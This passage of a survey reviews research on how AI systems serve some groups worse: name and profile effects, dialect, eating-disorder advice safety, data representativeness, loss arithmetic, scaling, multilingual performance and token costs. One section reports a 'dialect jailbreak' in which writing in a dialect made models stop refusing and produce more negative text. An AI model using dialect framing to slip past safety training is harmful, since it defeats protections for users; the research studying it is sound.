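The two teams also averaged over different material. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted wrong answers to exam questions, while Eloundou and colleagues averaged ratings over everything people ask ChatGPT, including many requests where a name could hardly matter. If a name made one answer in a thousand a point worse on a five-point scale, the average would fall by 0.001. That would be very hard to detect, although a few people would have received much worse answers.

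A third difference is that swapping names leaves the user's own words unchanged. Eloundou and colleagues point out that people in different groups write differently and about different things, and that their method cannot detect any bias this causes. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied one such difference, fluency in English. They had a language model translate real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at several levels of fluency, and collected answers from 34 open models to 5,000 of the English versions.

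More fluent requests generally got better answers. Each request received a score from 1 to 4 on several aspects of fluency. One extra point on a single aspect was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for making a model ten times larger. The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but their answers tended to match a request's weaker vocabulary and organization.

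This does not show that the models identified anyone as a foreigner and served them worse. Fluency included how fully a request developed its ideas, and a vague request is harder for anybody to answer well. Some translations had also lost part of the original meaning. Human checkers rated them 4.13 out of 5 for how well they preserved it. A chatbot that asks users with limited English what they meant might therefore help them more than one that ignores their nationality.

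### Profiles in memory

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how 15 models respond when they hold a fuller profile of the user. The researchers used an established test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, regardless of who the user is. The researchers dropped nine of the 42 questions because human annotators thought the answers might reasonably depend on a person's background. They then put a user profile in the model's memory, using either an advantaged version, with money and connections, or a disadvantaged one.

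| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Six of the 15 models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users. Qwen2.5 was more accurate for disadvantaged users, and GPT-OSS was more accurate with either profile than with none. For Claude and Llama, having a profile mattered far more than which one it was. Claude's accuracy fell almost 11 points with the advantaged profile and another 2.7 with the disadvantaged one, a difference of about one question on the 33-question test. The main problem for Claude and Llama is that they use information about the user to answer questions about somebody else, and social bias adds to it.

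Fang and colleagues also tried a remedy, training two small models on 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was correct and stated that the user's profile was irrelevant. In Gemma 2 2B, a 5.5-point gap in favor of advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap in favor of disadvantaged ones. In Qwen3 1.7B, the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became somewhat worse at following instructions, which is a drawback if users also want a chatbot to use what it remembers.

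Answer quality is easier to compare in programming, because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of who asked for it. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) described the user to two models in 18 ways, varying nationality, gender and experience, and collected more than 35,000 programs. The models mentioned these irrelevant details in up to 65 percent of responses, for example by opening with a greeting from the user's culture.

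The effect on the code was smaller and inconsistent. When the prompt described the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs were correct 1.54 percentage points less often on average, and 3.6 percent less often for the worst-affected description. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose by 3.4 to 5.7 percent for every description. Differences in style and maintainability were negligible, and security flaws followed no pattern by group. As in the emotion test, much of the effect seems to come from adding a description at all, since a general prejudice against certain programmers would not make one model less accurate on average and the other more accurate for every description.

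### Stating an identity and sounding like one

Alexei's biography states that his English is poor and is also written in poor English, so the first experiment cannot separate the two cues. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate them by asking two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user stated in standard English that he was Black, white or Singaporean. In others, he did not state his identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

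Across more than 24,000 responses, stating an identity and signaling it through dialect had opposite effects. When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often and their sentences were less similar to the original Wikipedia text. When the instruction was in dialect, refusals fell almost to zero and the sentences were slightly closer to Wikipedia than with standard English. The sentences were also more negative, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", after the tricks people use to get around safety training. They suggest that this training makes models react to explicit words such as "Black" but not to the same information in other forms.

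The experiment represented the dialect with a single instruction that the researchers wrote with a language model's help, not with the natural speech of people who use it. Similarity to Wikipedia is also only a proxy for accuracy. The result doesn't mean that dialect speakers are better off overall, because models that answer them readily can still produce harsh judgments of them, as a later section describes. It does show that a chatbot can pass a test in which users state their race and still treat people differently when they don't state it.

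### Advice that is safe for one person and not for another

In the experiments described so far, an ideal chatbot would mostly have ignored who was asking. Health advice, however, should depend on the person, because a diet that is sensible for one can be dangerous for another. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 questions from an online forum about eating disorders. Many used the community's jargon, which a well-informed reader would recognize as a warning sign. They put each question to three open models (Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 27B), once by itself and once with each of 16 short biographies.

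Another model, Claude, judged each answer for seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered behavior or helping someone hide symptoms. An answer earned two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. The safety score is the share of the 14 available points:

$$\text{safety}=\frac{1}{14}\sum_{k=1}^{7}s_k,\qquad s_k\in\{0,1,2\}$$

High-risk answers were about twice as common when the question came without a biography. An explicit sign of an eating disorder, such as a mention of relapse, raised the safety score by 10 to 14 percentage points, or about 1.5 to 2 points out of 14. The models could give safer advice but often didn't when the only evidence of danger was in the question itself.

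Their safety also differed significantly by race, gender and body size, with by far the largest gap for body size. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women, which would leave men, Black and Asian users and heavier people less protected. The body-size gap is the hardest to interpret because weight can be medically relevant and may justify some difference in advice, whereas a user's race doesn't justify less careful advice.

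Most safety tests would miss these problems because they score an answer without reference to any particular user. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how much this affects the scores. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money, using questions that revealed nothing about the user. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without a profile and then for each kind of person. The table gives the range of average scores across the three chatbots.

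| Advice | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. One question was how to get in shape for a big event, and the answer recommended a moderate cut in calories, regular exercise and no crash diets. That advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner with supportive friends and family, but it could seriously harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia and has few friends.

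The exact size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against a large set of human ones, and a model given details of someone's illness and debts may rate almost any advice lower. But the drop appeared for all three chatbots and in both fields, and the anorexia example shows that at least some of the danger is real.

Users may not be able to fix this by explaining their situation. In a second study, the team added details to the questions, using either what users said they would disclose or what professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither version fully closed the gap between the two ratings. A developer could prevent a chatbot from giving Alexei a worse science answer than Sharon Williams by making it ignore who its users are, but it would then recommend the same diet to the runner and the teenager.

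## Why small groups get larger errors

A system that ignores who its users are can still serve some of them worse than others. Training usually minimizes average loss, which a small group barely affects, and a small group also provides fewer examples to learn from. These two problems often occur together but have different remedies.

### What "representative" means

When a system fails a group, people often ask for more representative training data. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word through more than a century of statistics and conclude that it has no single precise meaning. Suppose a hospital wants 1,000 patient records to train a diagnostic model, and 5 percent of its patients belong to a minority. "Representative" could then mean any of these:

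- *Proportional*: the sample matches the population, so it includes 50 minority patients. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer argued for such an "approximate miniature" of the population in the 1890s.
- *Covering*: the sample includes at least a set number of people from every group, say 200, however many come from the others. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey of the field, describes coverage this way.
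- *Sufficient*: the sample includes enough people from each group for accurate predictions about that group. Nobody knows this number in advance, and it may be more than the hospital has.

These meanings conflict. Fifty minority patients are a proportional share but may be too few to learn from. With 200, the sample no longer matches the hospital's patients, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) warns that averages calculated from such a sample will differ from the true averages. Statisticians can correct for this. Jerzy Neyman's work in the 1930s helped establish that a sample can deliberately over-represent some groups, as long as the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

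Chasalow and Levy point out that "representation bias" can refer either to a sample that doesn't match the population or to poor results for a small group in a sample that does match. A developer who promises representative data could therefore deliver 50 minority records, exactly matching the group's share of the population, and still get poor results for that group.

No sample can match a population on every characteristic, so somebody also has to choose the groups. Chasalow and Levy recall a Jorge Luis Borges story about a congress meant to represent all of humanity, whose founders can't decide whether one delegate stands for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards.

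### The arithmetic of averages

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write a model's average loss as a sum over groups:

$$R=\sum_g \gamma_g R_g$$

Here $\gamma_g$ is a group's share of the population and $R_g$ is the average loss within that group. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, cutting its loss by one point lowers the overall average only as much as cutting everyone else's loss by about 0.05 points.

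Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0 for 95 percent of people and 1 for the other 5 percent, and a system must give everyone the same number, $\theta$. If the loss is the squared error, the average is

$$0.95\,\theta^2+0.05\,(1-\theta)^2$$

which is lowest at $\theta=0.05$. The table compares this output with the one that makes the two groups' errors equal.

| Output | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error |
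|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the output with the lowest average error, the minority's error is 361 times the majority's. Equalizing the two groups' errors lowers the minority's error but makes the average more than five times as large. Collecting a million more records in the same proportions would not help, because the best single output would still be 0.05.

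Now suppose the system can also use a feature that is always A for people in the majority and B for people in the minority. It can output 0 for A and 1 for B, and both groups' errors fall to zero. The groups' interests conflicted only because the system had to give everyone the same answer. Real features separate groups less neatly. A model also needs enough examples of B to learn the right answer for B, so a shortage of data can still hurt the minority.

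A group label is not always a useful feature of this kind. Rolf and colleagues found that adding group labels could make results worse for groups with few examples, probably because the model had too little data to learn anything specific to them. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that graded student essays. The model's scores were too high on average, probably because it pulled lower-scoring minority groups towards the overall average. Adding the students' demographic details introduced a new upward bias, which favored white students as well as Hispanic and economically disadvantaged ones. A feature helps when it explains why the right answers differ, and a student's race does not explain the score an essay deserves.

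Averages also hide the problem from anyone who checks only the overall score. If a system is 98 percent accurate for 95 percent of people and 70 percent accurate for the rest, its overall accuracy is

$$0.95\times 98+0.05\times 70=96.6 \text{ percent}$$

Suppose an update raises the majority's accuracy to 99 percent and lowers the minority's to 52. The overall score rises slightly, to 96.65 percent, so a developer judging by that score would release the update.

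Reporting results by group exposes these larger errors only if the developer has picked the right groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared the usual demographic categories with groups that an algorithm discovered, using a model that predicts whether a patient has an enlarged heart. Among the usual categories, the largest disparity was for Black patients, with accuracy 3 percentage points below average. One discovered group had an accuracy gap of 26 points. The model wrongly flagged more than 98 percent of the people in that group whose hearts were normal.

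### When badly served users leave

An error gap can grow if people stop using a system that works badly for them and the developer retrains it on data from those who stay. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled this loop with the equation

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

where $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction who stay when their group's error is $R_k$, and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals.

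If the fraction of each group that stays is one minus its error, and nobody new arrives, the system that outputs 0.05 for everyone loses most of its minority users in one round. Of 10,000 users, about 9,476 of the 9,500 in the majority stay, but only about 49 of the 500 in the minority do. The minority's share falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. The retrained system then outputs about 0.005, which raises the minority's error to 0.99, so only about 1 percent of the remaining 49 stay for another round.

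New arrivals slow this process, and real users are probably more patient. But Hashimoto and colleagues showed that the loop can start even between groups of equal size. In their simulation, two groups each gained 1,000 new users per round, and the classifier began with similarly high accuracy for both. Eventually, one group became slightly smaller by chance. The retrained classifier then fitted the larger group a little better, more of the smaller group left, and the imbalance grew. In most runs, one group's accuracy dropped quickly after about 300 rounds. They proved that this happens whenever a small change in group sizes affects errors enough, and those errors affect departures enough, to make the imbalance keep growing.

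Some evidence suggests that people use AI less when it works badly for them. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), a Microsoft study of 147 countries and economies, estimated that the share of people using AI was about 20 percent lower in countries whose main languages have little training data, after accounting for income, electricity, internet access and age. A comparison between countries can't distinguish people who stopped using AI from people who never started, or rule out every other difference between the countries as an explanation.

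Other users stay but switch to a language the system handles better. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) found that people used English disproportionately often with a free chatbot in places where it handled the local languages poorly. Their English conversations supplied no new examples of those languages. A group can therefore stop producing data in its own language even if none of its members stop using the system.

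### Training for the worst case

If a developer knows which group each person belongs to, it can train the model to reduce the highest group loss instead of the average. Hashimoto and colleagues used distributionally robust optimization for the common case in which nobody has recorded the groups. This method trains a model for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the actual one.

The developer first chooses the smallest group share to protect, say 10 percent, which determines how far the mix of examples may shift from the one in the data. Training then looks for the permitted mix on which the model does worst and adjusts the model to do better on it. If the worst-served group is at least as large as the chosen minimum, one permitted mix consists entirely of people from that group. That group's loss therefore cannot exceed the worst-case loss, even though nobody has identified its members.

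In practice, this comes down to minimizing

$$E\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ is a threshold. Examples with losses below the threshold count for nothing, and high losses count disproportionately. With a threshold of 0.2, losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 contribute 0, 0.01 and 0.49. The last loss is three times the middle one but has 49 times the influence.

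Hashimoto and colleagues tested the robust method on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They assigned each online worker ten tweets in one of the two dialects to copy out with a system's help, then asked how satisfied the worker was and whether they would keep using it. They used 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would change over time. The method raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70 to 85 percent, while the majority's figures fell only slightly. However, the workers were copying other people's words, and their stated willingness to keep using a system may overstate how many would actually do so.

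The method can make the average worse, as the move from 0.05 to 0.5 did in the table. It also gives extra weight to any example with a high loss, including mislabeled records and data planted to disrupt training, which statisticians would normally try to discard. It may concentrate on a few unusual members of a group that is otherwise well served. For this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

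They link the method to the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favors whatever arrangement is best for the worst-off group. Critics of Rawls object that this is too risk-averse because it accepts large losses for most people in exchange for small gains for a few. In the example, equalizing the errors multiplies the majority's error by 100 to cut the minority's by 72 percent. A developer who can find a feature that separates the groups avoids that tradeoff.

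### How much a group's own data helps

Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's loss falls as a dataset grows:

$$R_g\approx \frac{A_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}}+\frac{B_g}{n^{\,q_g}}+C_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group and $n$ is the total number from all groups. The first term shrinks only when the developer adds data from the group, while the second shrinks with data from any group. $C_g$ is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. The other symbols are constants estimated from experiments.

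The relative benefit of data from the same group and from other groups varied widely across the five datasets studied. When a model had to tell whether the animal or vehicle in a photograph moved by air or land, only examples from the same group helped. For images of skin lesions, data from older patients improved results for people under 55, but data from younger patients did almost nothing for people 55 and over. Both kinds of data mattered for predicting the star ratings of book reviews.

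The smaller the exponent $p_g$, the more data it takes to halve the first term. For the older skin patients, $p_g$ was about 0.20, so it would take $2^5$, or 32, times as many images of them. For the animal photographs, $p_g$ was 0.47, so it would take about 4.4 times as many. Rolf and colleagues warn that such estimates are imprecise.

Even a developer who cares only about average error should often collect more than a proportional share of data from a small group. Early examples from a group reduce its error more than later ones, so the thousandth record from a minority can lower the average more than the twenty-thousandth from the majority. If the groups differ only in size and the exponent is 0.5, the formula implies that a group making up 5 percent of the population should supply about 12 percent of the data. In the experiments, average loss barely changed across a wide range of mixes,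 while the losses of individual groups changed considerably, so a developer can often reduce a minority's error without raising the average much.

Counting each minority example more heavily during training is easier than collecting more examples, but giving 50 records four times the weight does not add the information that another 150 would. Reweighting helped most when a group was very small, though less than a well-chosen dataset did, and it made results worse on the book reviews.

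### Whether more data closes the gap

More data from a group does not always make a model more accurate for that group, so scarce data may not explain the model's larger errors on it. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, using chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits. They took a trained model and trained it further on 11 datasets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether all or none of the new images came from them. The skin model was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the original data nor the model's poor initial results on that group reliably predicted whether more of its data would help.

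What did predict it was how differently the model represented the groups internally. The digits show why. Alloula and colleagues trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones, using red and green images. Its accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many red digits it had trained on, because color has nothing to do with being odd. Its accuracy on digits under five fell sharply when these were missing, because a 7 reveals little about the shape of a 2. They also proved a limit for two models that share the same internal representation but learn from different mixes:

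$$|\text{change in a group's accuracy}|\le 2\varepsilon+|\text{change in overall accuracy}|$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the two groups' representations differ among people with the same correct answer, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If $\varepsilon$ is close to 0, changing the mix can do little for either group specifically.

The team used this measure to predict which ways of balancing the data would help two large radiology models. Balancing by gender or race had little effect, as predicted, while balancing by imaging procedure or camera view raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. These experiments changed each group's share of the data but not the total amount, and they used coarse categories such as white and non-white. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse the result to justify not collecting data on marginalized groups.

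Adding data can also do harm. Rolf and colleagues found that 7,401 of the skin images came from a single study containing only benign lesions, and that leaving this study out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies. The data must also measure the right thing, because more examples of a faulty proxy only make a model better at predicting the proxy.

Finally, the gap closes only if a model improves faster for the small group than for everyone else. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* by comparing how well language models predicted text in American English and in other countries' English. When they trained a model of fixed size on a larger amount of general text, its predictions improved at nearly the same rate for every country, so the gaps remained.

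### Whether larger models close it

Held and colleagues also trained 255 models with different amounts of computation, $F$, and tracked the ratio of one group's error to another's:

$$G(F)=\frac{E_{\text{group}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)}=\gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

The relative gap narrows if $\Delta\beta$ is negative and widens if it is positive. If errors of 10 and 20 percent fall to 1 and 2 percent, the ratio is still two, although the difference has shrunk from ten percentage points to one.

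Increasing computation narrowed the gap between academic subjects. With one training dataset, the models' loss on humanities questions began 29 percent worse than on science and engineering and ended within 5 percent after a hundredfold increase. Differences between countries did not consistently shrink. With each tenfold increase, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5 percent on American English, but Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Varieties with more English speakers online generally did better (correlation 0.82 to 0.84). Predictions improved for every variety, so Nigerian users would still get a better model, but they would benefit less than Americans. The models were small by commercial standards, and Held and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how closely such differences correspond to a model's usefulness.

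Other recent tests are just as mixed. In *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a multilingual test of AI agents, larger models performed more evenly across languages in two model families and less evenly in three. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that the largest Llama 3.1 model it tested spotted bias against different groups more evenly than a smaller one, though a model that spots bias can still be biased itself. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that larger models tended to treat groups less equally when asked to compare the groups directly.

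Increasing a model's size seems to help least with people and things that break the usual pattern. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested models on pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object usually hint at the type of car. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when both hints were right, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. A larger model can exploit a common pattern more fully, but this does not help in cases where the pattern is misleading.

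The most encouraging result comes from a very large increase in data. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion examples from the web. At that scale, performance had largely stopped improving on many common Western-centric tests, but it kept improving on tests of cultural diversity and on languages with little data. The gap between the majority and smaller groups can close in this way because the majority has little left to gain. Wang and colleagues also found that filtering the data for quality, which developers do to improve overall results, can remove some of the cultural diversity behind those gains.

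## Languages, dialects and accents

Many of the larger errors for small groups come from a shortage of data, which is easiest to see in languages. Central Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, has so little text in Arabic script that a model may learn almost nothing from it. Models have learned English thoroughly and can understand what speakers of African American English write, but may still rate these speakers lower for their dialect. Similarly, a system may mishear people who speak to it aloud, or it may recognize every word and still give a worse answer because of their accent.

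### Languages and speakers

A developer can reach most of the world's people with well under 1 percent of its roughly 7,000 languages. *Babel* (2025), which introduces a model built for wide language coverage, lists 25 languages with about 7 billion speakers, or more than 90 percent of the world's population. That total probably counts some people twice, such as those who speak both Hindi and English, but the 25 languages still cover a majority.

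A language can have many speakers but little data for training AI. *How well does AI speak your language?*, an August 2026 World Bank blog post by the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler, compares each language's number of speakers with its number of web addresses. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers and little presence online. Bengali has about 237 million native speakers, three times as many as German. *Structural Silence* (2026) counts roughly 30 billion tokens of Bengali in a major collection of Indian-language text and 2 trillion tokens of English, about 67 times as many, in another public collection. AI companies use their own mixtures of data, so this ratio is only a rough guide to what their models are trained on.

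Researchers have to test how well a model performs in each language, because data alone doesn't show it. *Zuse* (2026) reports results in 210 languages for a mid-sized model, Zuse-27B, which answered questions about short passages and sorted texts into seven topics. The model scored at least 85 percent in 115 languages and below 60 percent in 25. Four of the five weakest languages use the scripts N'Ko (West Africa), Ol Chiki (India) or Tifinagh (North Africa), and the model scored 28 to 31 percent on them. On Central Kanuri in Arabic script, it scored 22 percent, no better than a program that always names the most common topic. Recognizing a text's topic is much easier than explaining a diagnosis in the same language, so the model probably serves fewer than 115 languages well.

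Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, set a harder test. They had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. In one game, a model describes a word without using certain related words. A program checks every move against the rules, so nobody has to write reference answers in Maltese. The score combines reliability with skill:

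$$\text{score}=100\times(\text{share of games completed})\times(\text{average quality of completed games})$$

A model that completes 90 percent of its games with an average quality of 0.8 scores 72. The table gives the results in six languages for two commercial models and two whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 from China and Mistral Large 3 from France.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Mistral Large 3 |
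|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| Chinese | 91.3 | 73.9 | 71.3 | 50.7 |
| Spanish | 85.2 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 45.1 |
| Greek | 91.4 | 75.5 | 69.9 | 34.7 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 12.3 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 19.3 |

GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English, while Mistral's score fell by more than three-quarters. Both commercial models beat all seven open ones in every official EU language. The open models scored higher in languages with more text in public web crawls (correlation 0.72), but the commercial models' scores were almost unrelated to the amount of text (0.03 and 0.06).

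Hakimov and colleagues conclude that equal performance is possible but that public web text alone cannot produce it. The first conclusion has better support than the second. OpenAI and Anthropic may have bought or commissioned text in small languages, or they may have trained models that transfer more of what they learn from one language to another. Size alone does not explain the gap, because Mistral Large 3 is far larger than two open models that beat it on average.

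Small differences in the table mean little, because the team ran each language once and native speakers checked the game files in only six languages. Claude scored lower in Spanish than in Irish, even though far less text exists in Irish, so chance or a flaw in the translated games probably affected some scores. The test also leaves out most languages of Africa and of South and Southeast Asia, where shortages of text are often more severe, so a good result in Maltese is weak evidence of performance in Kanuri.

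Popular rankings can hide weak performance in these languages. *Arena* is a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public collection connected with the site and found that 76.3 percent were in English, compared with an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Some Hindi speakers may have chosen to write in English, but their votes would still be almost no evidence of how well a chatbot answers in Hindi.

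### Where gaps have narrowed

Results in Bengali, like the commercial results in Maltese and Irish, are a sign of progress. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) compared open models on the same tests in English and Bengali, using a second model to judge the answers so that correct ones in an unexpected format would still count. Accuracy in Bengali was about 30 percentage points lower than in English for the smaller models, but only 9 to 13 points lower for the largest models of the same families.

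The performance gap between Nigerian and American English widened as models grew, but that comparison used the ratio of errors, while this one uses the difference in accuracy. By either measure, the model improved for students who use it in Bengali.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have also helped. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages. The reasoning models were more accurate than the others, both in languages with a lot of data and in those with little, and the gaps between languages were smaller than in earlier generations of models.

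Progress looks larger given how poorly some earlier models performed. *Structural Silence* cites a 2024 finding that some multilingual models with billions of parameters were worse at predicting text in languages with little data than a bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it. A model that does worse than this has learned almost nothing useful about the language.

### What the same sentence costs

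Speakers of some languages pay more even when a model answers them equally well, because use is priced by the token and their text takes more tokens. A tokenizer cuts text into these tokens before a model processes it. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single characters or bytes. A program finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large sample of text, adds it to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common English words such as "language" end up as single tokens, while words that are rare in the sample stay in pieces. Hakimov and colleagues found about 1.4 tokens per word in English and about 3 in Maltese.

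Companies that sell access to a model through an API, the interface that other software uses, normally charge by the token. Marketplace's *The hidden cost of using AI in another language* (2026) uses this sentence as an example: "People should benefit from AI, regardless of the language they speak." It has 11 words and two punctuation marks, so if each is one token, the sentence takes 13. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found that GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 2.37 times as many tokens for teaching material in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, as for the same material in English. At that ratio, the Yoruba version of the sentence would take

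$$13\times 2.37\approx 31 \text{ tokens}$$

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, processing a million such sentences would cost $130 in English and about $310 in Yoruba. A model that can handle 100,000 tokens at once can also take in only as much Yoruba text as would fill about 42,000 tokens in English. Each token in the answer requires another round of computation, which adds delay and uses energy.

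Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script cannot be the whole explanation. Roy and colleagues call their Yoruba figure exploratory, and they checked their Bengali and Hindi material more thoroughly. Marketplace also links to an analysis by the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research whose headline gives the extra cost as up to 17 times. That figure is an extreme, and the usual extra cost in European languages is much smaller.

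Counting tokens per word can exaggerate the cost, because one Finnish word often expresses what takes several in English. Hakimov and colleagues therefore also calculated the cost of playing the games. Across all nine models, the median non-English language cost 31 percent more than English and scored 10 percent lower. In Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much to run and earned 58 percent of its English score, so each dollar bought roughly a quarter of the score it did in English. Gemma 4 was an exception, giving better value in twelve languages than in English.

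A school in Lagos that builds a Yoruba tutor on a commercial model has to pay this bill, unlike someone using a free chatbot. The school may then have to offer students fewer lessons or a weaker model, so the expense can become a quality-of-service harm even if the original model is equally good in both languages.

The gap in token counts between English and other languages may have narrowed somewhat since 2023. *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* (2023) found that the tokenizer behind ChatGPT and GPT-4 needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English. In the 2026 tests, Italian took at most 1.9 tokens per word and English about 1.4, a ratio of at most about 1.4. But the two studies used different measures, and Hakimov and colleagues found nearly the same pattern across companies. Finnish, Estonian, Greek and several other EU languages still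 took 2.6 to 3.1 tokens per word.

Researchers disagree about whether splitting words into more pieces also makes a model less accurate. Lundin and colleagues found that more tokens per word consistently predicted lower accuracy in the African languages. That could be because fragments are harder to learn from, or because languages with little text get both a poor tokenizer and poor training. GPT-5.4's score in Maltese favors the second explanation, at least for models with enough training of the right kind. A better tokenizer would still lower costs. Lundin and colleagues calculate that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training, which is true if most of that cost comes from comparing every token with every other.

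### Dialect and the matched-guise test

African American English has its own grammar. For example, "She be working late" means that she regularly works late, not that she is working late now. But many listeners treat such features as mistakes. In the 1960s, linguists developed the matched-guise technique to measure this kind of prejudice. They played recordings of the same message in different accents or languages and asked people to rate the speakers. Since the message stayed the same, differences in the ratings revealed attitudes that the listeners might not have admitted.

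Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They took tweets in African American English, paired them with versions in Standard American English, and asked models to complete a sentence about the kind of person who would write each one. They never mentioned race. For a word $x$ such as "lazy", they calculated

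$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid a_i)}{P(x\mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the two versions of tweet $i$, $n$ is the number of pairs and $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the word. A score of zero means that dialect made no difference. If "lazy" is twice as likely after the African American version of every tweet, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Hofmann's team then gave them an imaginary trial in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted about 69 percent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62 percent of those who wrote in Standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life in prison and execution, they chose execution about 28 percent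 of the time for defendants who used African American English and 23 percent for those who used Standard American English. No court was using the models this way, and a real case would contain other evidence, but dialect should not have influenced the decisions.

According to Haq and Saldías's summary of the results, the models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named the group, but judged people harshly when only their dialect suggested they were African American. This difference was largest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback.

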